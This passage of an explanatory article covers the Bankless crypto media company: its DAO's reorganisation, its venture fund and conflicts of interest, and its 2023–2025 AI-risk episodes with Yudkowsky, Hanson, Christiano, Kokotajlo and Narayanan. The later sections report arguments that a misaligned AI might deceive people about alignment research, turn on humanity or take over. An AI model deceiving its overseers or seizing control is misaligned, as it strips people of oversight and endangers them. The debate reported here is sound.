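The two accounts are consistent. The grant dispute led the founders to propose a split, and members then spent most of a year deciding how to respond. In May 2024 they voted on whether to reorganise the DAO or close it and share out the treasury, as BanklessDAO's *The Three Options* (2024) explains. Only members who had locked up their BANK before December 2023 could vote, which would have excluded anyone who bought the token after the dispute in the hope of a payout.

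They kept the DAO going under a new name, Black Flag DAO. According to the group's *Deciding on a New Name*, the name was meant to make it independent of both the Bankless brand and the company, and members heard it on a community call on 8 October 2024. The name kept part of the group's identity, since the black flag had been a BanklessDAO symbol. By February 2025 the group was setting up a legal entity in the Marshall Islands, according to the notes for Black Flag DAO's *Membership Transition and March 2 Staking Deadline for Legacy Members* (2025).

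### Bankless Ventures

While the DAO was struggling for money, the founders were raising a venture fund. CoinDesk's *Hosts of Bankless Podcast Raising $35M Crypto Venture Fund* (2023) broke the news on 2 March. The general partners, who choose the investments, were to be Adams, Hoffman and Ben Lakoff, a friend of Hoffman's who had invested in start-ups. Hoffman had first suggested a fund in mid-2021, but he and Adams decided to focus on the media business until the boom ended.

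By late April, investors had promised about three-quarters of the money. According to Hoffman's *Founder's Statement* (2023), they included Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm a16z, and Chris Dixon, who founded its crypto arm. Both had been guests on the podcast the year before.

The fund came to just under $40 million and had invested 90 percent of it by January 2025. It usually put in about $500,000 at a time, enough for up to 70 or so investments. Hoffman listed four areas in which it had done well:

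- restaking, which uses ether already staked on Ethereum to secure other services as well
- systems that produce short proofs that a computation is correct
- networks built on top of Bitcoin
- projects that combine crypto with AI

Hoffman reported that the investments were worth 2.3 times what the fund had paid. This is mostly a paper gain, because the figure includes shares and tokens the fund hasn't sold, and new tokens can be hard to sell at their quoted price. He said he hoped to report cash returned to investors next time, a stricter measure. He also announced a second fund with a target of $50 million.

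The fund is legally separate from the media company, but it uses the same name, and two of its three partners host the podcast. Lakoff runs the fund full time. Adams and Hoffman take no salary and earn money from it only if its investments do well.

### The conflict of interest

The hosts own crypto assets and stakes in start-ups, run a crypto fund and sell advertising to crypto companies. Listeners who hear them praise a type of product may reasonably wonder whether they would say the same if they had nothing to gain.

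Their first reply is that they have never claimed to be neutral. The disclosure policy on Bankless begins "We're not journalists," calls the hosts "explorers and investors like you" and argues that owning what they discuss gives their work "integrity and weight". Ownership does show that they believe what they say, at least when they buy, but it also gives them a reason to keep saying it after the evidence has changed.

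Their second reply is that they disclose their investments. Each main contributor has to list every private crypto investment and advisory role, any collectible worth more than $10,000, and any crypto asset that makes up more than 5 percent of their portfolio or 0.1 percent of a token's supply. The policy also covers the fund's investments. The rules are fairly broad but leave gaps. Someone with a $10 million portfolio, for instance, could hold $400,000 of a widely owned token without listing it. Updates are due weekly according to the policy but monthly according to the disclosure sheet itself (Bankless, 2025). Either way, readers may learn of a sale only after it has happened.

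When the fund launched, Hoffman added rules for the podcast. Bankless would not accept money for interviews or newsletters, would label its advertising, and would charge fund-backed companies the same rates as anyone else. He said he and Adams had made "many dozens" of personal investments and had never used the show to promote them. Lakoff told CoinDesk the two would stop making private deals once the fund had outside money. The last personal investment publicly listed for Adams dates from February 2023, which is consistent with that promise.

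These rules cover favours to particular companies but not promotion of a whole sector, which Hoffman presented as one of the fund's strengths when he was raising the second fund. "We drive education and understanding about the sectors that we also invest in," he wrote, adding that Bankless could "direct attention, talent and capital" towards them while staying neutral about individual companies. For example, the fund might own part of a restaking start-up while the hosts make several enthusiastic episodes about restaking. If they never mention the start-up, they keep their promise, but the episodes can still help it find customers and investors, and Adams and Hoffman can profit from that.

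This is the strongest evidence for the objection because it comes from the founders' own pitch to investors, but it doesn't show that they praise ideas they think are bad. Investors tend to put money into things they already believe in, and the two had promoted Ethereum for years before they had a fund. Hoffman sold his ether in 2026, which shows that he can abandon a position in public.

Some of the show's guests also advise the fund. Justin Drake, an Ethereum researcher who has debated staking and quantum computing on the show, became an adviser in 2023, as did Anthony Sassano, another regular guest. Listeners need to know about these connections to judge the conversations, although Drake's expertise is not in doubt and an adviser can still be the best person to interview. Bankless has disclosed such a link at least once. Its listing for Arnav Pagidyala's crypto predictions for 2026 identified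 him as an investor at Bankless Ventures and said he was betting on those predictions.

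## The AI-risk interviews of 2023, from the recordings

Bankless released its first episode on AI, "We're All Gonna Die" (episode 159), on 20 February 2023, about two weeks before news of the founders' venture fund broke. The guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment.

ChatGPT prompted the hosts' interest. Adams said in the interview that more than 100 million people had tried it and it had written him a poem he found almost human. Hoffman mentioned the running joke about people quitting their jobs to launch ChatGPT start-ups.

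It is unclear which of them suggested Yudkowsky. It may have been Adams, since he told Yudkowsky that he had read a lot of his writing and heard podcasts with him, including one from 2018. There was also a crypto connection, because Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had given money to MIRI. Although Adams knew Yudkowsky's work, he wasn't ready for what he heard, and said afterwards that he had not listened to the full case for AI risk for some time, if ever.

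### The interview with Yudkowsky

Adams first asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT. Yudkowsky said not at all, because it wasn't smart enough to do much harm. At the time, ChatGPT struggled with long multiplication unless the user gave it the right instructions. By late 2026, AI models could often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Adams then asked whether a superintelligence would be a chat box, a robot in a secret government laboratory, or something a student could make by accident. Yudkowsky answered that most people can't predict next week's price of Microsoft shares better than the market does, and no human can improve on the moves of a top chess program. A superintelligence, he said, would have that kind of advantage over all of humanity at everything. Adams asked how people would experience such a thing. Yudkowsky replied that they mostly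 wouldn't, because they would be dead. "What?" said Adams, laughing. According to the timestamps in Bankless's notes, this was less than 33 minutes into the episode.

Yudkowsky made much of his argument in response to Adams, who was looking for ways around it. Adams asked why an AI couldn't treat people like a gentle parent, or at least ignore them as people mostly ignore ants. Yudkowsky agreed that kind minds are possible but said nobody knows how to build one. He compared training an AI to evolution, which selected humans only for passing on their genes, yet humans use condoms. Training an AI towards one goal could likewise produce an AI that wants something else. If what it wants has nothing to do with people, it has no reason to spare them, and it can use their atoms for its own purposes.

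Adams said "the 10-year-old in me" wanted to ask his next questions. He asked whether good AIs could fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky said there wouldn't be any good ones, because the first very powerful AI would kill everyone before anybody learned how to make a good one. Adams then asked why everyone building AI couldn't agree to be careful, given that the world had avoided nuclear war. Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a bomb that anyone could make from laundry detergent. It would produce gold until the pile got too large, then ignite the atmosphere, and nobody could calculate how large was too large. Companies would keep adding detergent to get more gold, and governments would struggle to agree on a limit.

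Both answers depend on there being no second chance. Yudkowsky said that with unlimited retries, researchers could probably solve alignment in about 50 years, as they do in other hard fields. Someone who expects smaller, survivable failures first can accept most of what he said about evolution and still be much more hopeful.

Nearly an hour and a half into the interview, Adams abandoned the last part of his agenda, saying "it all kind of feels pointless". He had planned to discuss crypto, AI and the metaverse, a loose name for shared virtual worlds, and to ask whether crypto developers were building a system of money and property rights that AIs could later use against people.

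Adams asked what a worried listener should do, and how people who had made money in crypto could help. Yudkowsky had few suggestions. He advised successful crypto investors against starting their own research groups, and he wasn't sure what MIRI would do with another $50 million, except hold it until a good use came up. Adams then compared himself and Hoffman to patients with a terminal diagnosis and asked how long they had. Yudkowsky said it could be three years or fifteen, and that he didn't expect it to take fifty unless a catastrophe set civilisation back.

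Adams then said that a patient would want a second opinion, and asked whom to talk to. Yudkowsky named four people, including Paul Christiano, whom he called the main technical voice on the other side, and the economist Robin Hanson. Bankless released interviews with both within about nine weeks.

### How the hosts reacted

Adams and Hoffman recorded the introduction after the interview. Adams warned listeners to skip the episode if they weren't ready for an existential crisis. "I'm leaving this episode shaken," he said. He wanted to refute some of Yudkowsky's claims but admitted, "I don't even know enough to fully disagree with anything he's saying."

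He also criticised his own interviewing, saying that he had asked too many questions at once and that the bleakness of the answers had caught him unprepared. The recording supports the first complaint, since Yudkowsky twice remarked that Adams had put several questions together. A bigger problem was that neither host knew enough to test the answers. When Adams asked Yudkowsky to give the best case for the experts who disagreed with him, Yudkowsky mostly criticised them instead, saying that the famous scientists hadn't engaged with the arguments and that the better-informed critics were blindly optimistic. The hosts didn't challenge this, and Hoffman went on to compare the situation to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people ignore an approaching comet.

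Hoffman was calmer. He said he usually responded to this sort of thing with "whatever" and got on with his life, and he told Adams he hadn't expected it to hit him so hard. Adams asked, half joking, for counselling, and Hoffman, who has a psychology degree, offered to put his "psych hat" on. The two differed more in temperament than in opinion. Hoffman also thought the agenda had become pointless, and near the end of the interview he said he had been lost for words for a while.

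The hosts talked it over for half an hour in Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), which came out the next day. They normally kept these recordings for paying members but made this one free, explaining that the fate of humanity might depend on it.

### The question session and the collectible

Yudkowsky had offered to answer listeners' questions, and returned for a live audio session on Twitter. Adams was more sceptical this time, partly because he was passing on other people's objections. One listener argued that an AI on the internet would still need humans to do physical work. Yudkowsky replied that it would need them only at first, to build equipment that could replace them. Another asked why an AI wouldn't leave Earth and let people be. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that cared about humans even slightly would spare them, but said that making it care slightly is as hard as making it care completely.

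Adams also raised the charge of "doomerism" with Yudkowsky, that every generation thinks it is the last. Yudkowsky answered that you can infer very little about AI from earlier false alarms. People avoided nuclear war chiefly because everyone could see what would happen and nobody stood to profit, and he thought those reasons didn't apply to AI.

Then Adams asked whether a nearly superintelligent AI could work out how to solve alignment for us. Yudkowsky called this circular, because an AI that wanted to give an honest answer would already be aligned. He added that people would find it hard to tell whether the answer was a lie. He preferred to give an AI a narrower job whose results people could check more easily.

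Adams ended by asking Yudkowsky to imagine that humanity was still alive in 100 years and explain how it had survived. Yudkowsky said somebody would have solved alignment, and he described "beings of light" living in computers powered by the Sun, with Earth perhaps kept as a park. Adams thanked him for ending with some hope. Adams may find that future less attractive than Hoffman would. In a Bankless interview with the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, Adams contrasted himself with Hoffman, who he said was "all in" on transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to outgrow human limits.

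The company also sold the Yudkowsky episode as a digital collectible. The artwork came from a passage in which he says nobody knows how to create good AIs, and Bankless promised 10 percent of the proceeds to MIRI. It made a similar collectible for the Christiano interview, with 10 percent going to BanklessDAO, according to the Bankless listing.

### Second opinions from Hanson and Christiano

Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about AI for more than a decade, came on the show in April. In Bankless' *We're Not Going to Die* (2023), he argued that a civil war among many AIs is more likely than rule by a single superintelligent one. Yudkowsky's scenario requires one system to get far ahead of the rest. If many systems of similar strength develop together, the others can resist any that tries to take over. This resembles Adams's childhood question about good AIs fighting bad ones, though Hanson's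 AIs don't have to be good as long as they are rivals. The show notes also raise the less reassuring possibility that humans become the AIs' pets. Hanson considered regulation of AI a greater threat than AI itself.

Christiano had led a team that worked on aligning language models at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He then started his own non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023) focuses mainly on how big and how hard the alignment problem is, and how far people can solve it. Paying members could hear it from 22 April.

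Christiano put the chance of a catastrophe for humanity from misaligned AI at 10 to 20 percent, according to Hoffman in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky about how it would happen. Yudkowsky had told the hosts that a superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people. Christiano thought it more likely that people would first put AI to work everywhere, until anyone could see that the systems could kill us if they turned on us. That would leave more time to notice the danger and respond, though people may not use it.

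Bankless advertised the Christiano episode as part of "a mission to calm our fears on AI", but it didn't calm Hoffman, who had been the relaxed one in February. In his newsletter piece he called 10 to 20 percent "low(ish)" odds, but far too high with the whole human species at stake. He wrote that "we're sounding the alarm" and asked readers to spread the word.

Hoffman also gave the fullest explanation of why a crypto show should care about AI. Since its early days, the show had covered "Moloch", a nickname for situations in which everyone would gain by cooperating but each has a reason to cheat. Hoffman considered AI perhaps the largest such trap people will face in their lifetimes, because a company that slows down for safety falls behind one that doesn't. Adams had called the problem "a giant Moloch trap" in the conversation with Yudkowsky.

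The piece uses "we", but only Hoffman signed it, so it is weak evidence of what Adams thought by then. The notes for the Hanson and Christiano interviews don't show which host asked what, or record any change of mind by Adams. He had sought out other experts, as he said he would, but had not publicly sided with any of them.

### How far the episode spread

A saved copy of the episode's YouTube page, Bankless (2023), shows 294,537 views but not the date of the count. The figure leaves out people who listened on podcast apps and includes people who stopped after a few minutes. It is still a large audience for a nearly two-hour conversation on a subject Bankless had not covered before.

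The written responses are better evidence that people took the interview seriously. Volunteers transcribed both the interview and the question session, and one of them spent more than eight hours correcting the second. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope wrote a detailed rebuttal, the sort of technical challenge that Adams had wanted to make but couldn't. In *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) argued that human values are not especially complex and that current training methods can teach them to an AI. He also thought that deep learning, the method behind systems like ChatGPT, is too unlike other fields for comparisons to help much. If he is right, Yudkowsky's comparisons with rockets and computer security are weaker evidence. Pope wrote the piece partly because he had seen complaints that optimists tended not to engage with the pessimists' specific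 arguments.

It is much harder to show that the episode changed the wider debate. Concern about AI was rising quickly anyway. ChatGPT was only a few months old, and by the time of the Christiano interview the physicist Max Tegmark had joined calls for a six-month pause in AI development. MIRI began to put more effort into policy in 2023, even though Yudkowsky had told Adams that anyone hoping for a political solution didn't understand the technical problem. But MIRI said people had become more open to its concerns because of developments such as ChatGPT's release. The interview probably brought Yudkowsky's argument to many crypto investors who hadn't heard it. Some of them may have acted on it, but the view count can't show whether they did.

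### Limitless and the 2025 debate

AI later became a regular subject for the company, though more for Hoffman than for Adams. In 2025 Bankless moved its AI episodes to a separate show, Limitless, on which Adams described himself as an occasional guest host. By June 2026 Limitless had released 192 episodes, about one every two days, and ranked 87th among technology podcasts on Apple's US chart, according to My Podcast Data's *Limitless*. By then Adams had cut back to the weekly crypto news episode. The founders' venture fund had also invested in projects that combine crypto with AI.

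Adams made his fullest remarks on AI risk after 2023 in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025), a debate released on 4 June that he moderated with Hoffman. He said its central question had been "keeping me up at night" since the Yudkowsky interview. He wanted to know whether AI is a tool people can control, like electricity or the internet, or something closer to a new species.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for the view of AI as a new species. *AI 2027*, which he helped write, forecasts that AI will first automate programming, then AI research, and soon become superintelligent. He estimated that AI research would go about 25 times faster once AI was slightly better than the best human researchers. One of his methods was to imagine a company whose staff work 30 times as fast but have only a thirtieth of the computing power for each step, then ask real researchers how much that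 shortage would slow them down. He expected superintelligence to transform the economy in about a year, and had moved his best guess for its arrival from 2027 to 2028.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thought the change would take decades. He argued that most work is more like writing than chess. A faster computer wins more chess games, but a writer is held back by limited knowledge of the world and by disagreement over what good writing is. He added that hospitals, banks and law firms will decide how much authority to give AI and have reasons to be careful. Air Canada, for example, had to compensate a customer after its chatbot gave out wrong information.

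Adams distinguished between what an AI can do and what people allow it to do, and asked Kokotajlo whether the two could remain separate. Kokotajlo said they could in principle, but he expected companies with superintelligent AI to tell the government that China would win unless they could use the technology freely, and the government to agree. He compared the result to aliens landing on Earth and doubling in number every six months. Adams asked Narayanan how that could be normal technology. Narayanan said people could choose not to let AIs act like a colony of aliens.

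The disagreement was partly political, and it returned to Adams's 2023 question of why everyone can't simply agree to be careful. Narayanan thought that voters, courts and cautious businesses could restrain the AI companies. Kokotajlo thought they would lose if they waited until the companies already had superintelligence. Both agreed that about fifteen more years to prepare would make the outcome safer.

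The format suited Adams better than the Yudkowsky interview. He brought seven topics, and each guest could challenge the other's technical claims, so he didn't have to. He didn't give his own probability of disaster or say who had won. At the end he admitted he couldn't understand how informed, sincere people could put the risk anywhere from almost nothing to near certainty.

Kokotajlo, who trained as a philosopher, said that clever people disagree about everything. "But, like, when the stakes are this high?" Adams asked. Kokotajlo didn't see why high stakes would make them agree. Narayanan thought the split began with the present, because the two sides don't even agree on how quickly people are adopting AI now. He said they also trust different kinds of evidence and live among people who think as they do, which was part of why he had left Silicon Valley.
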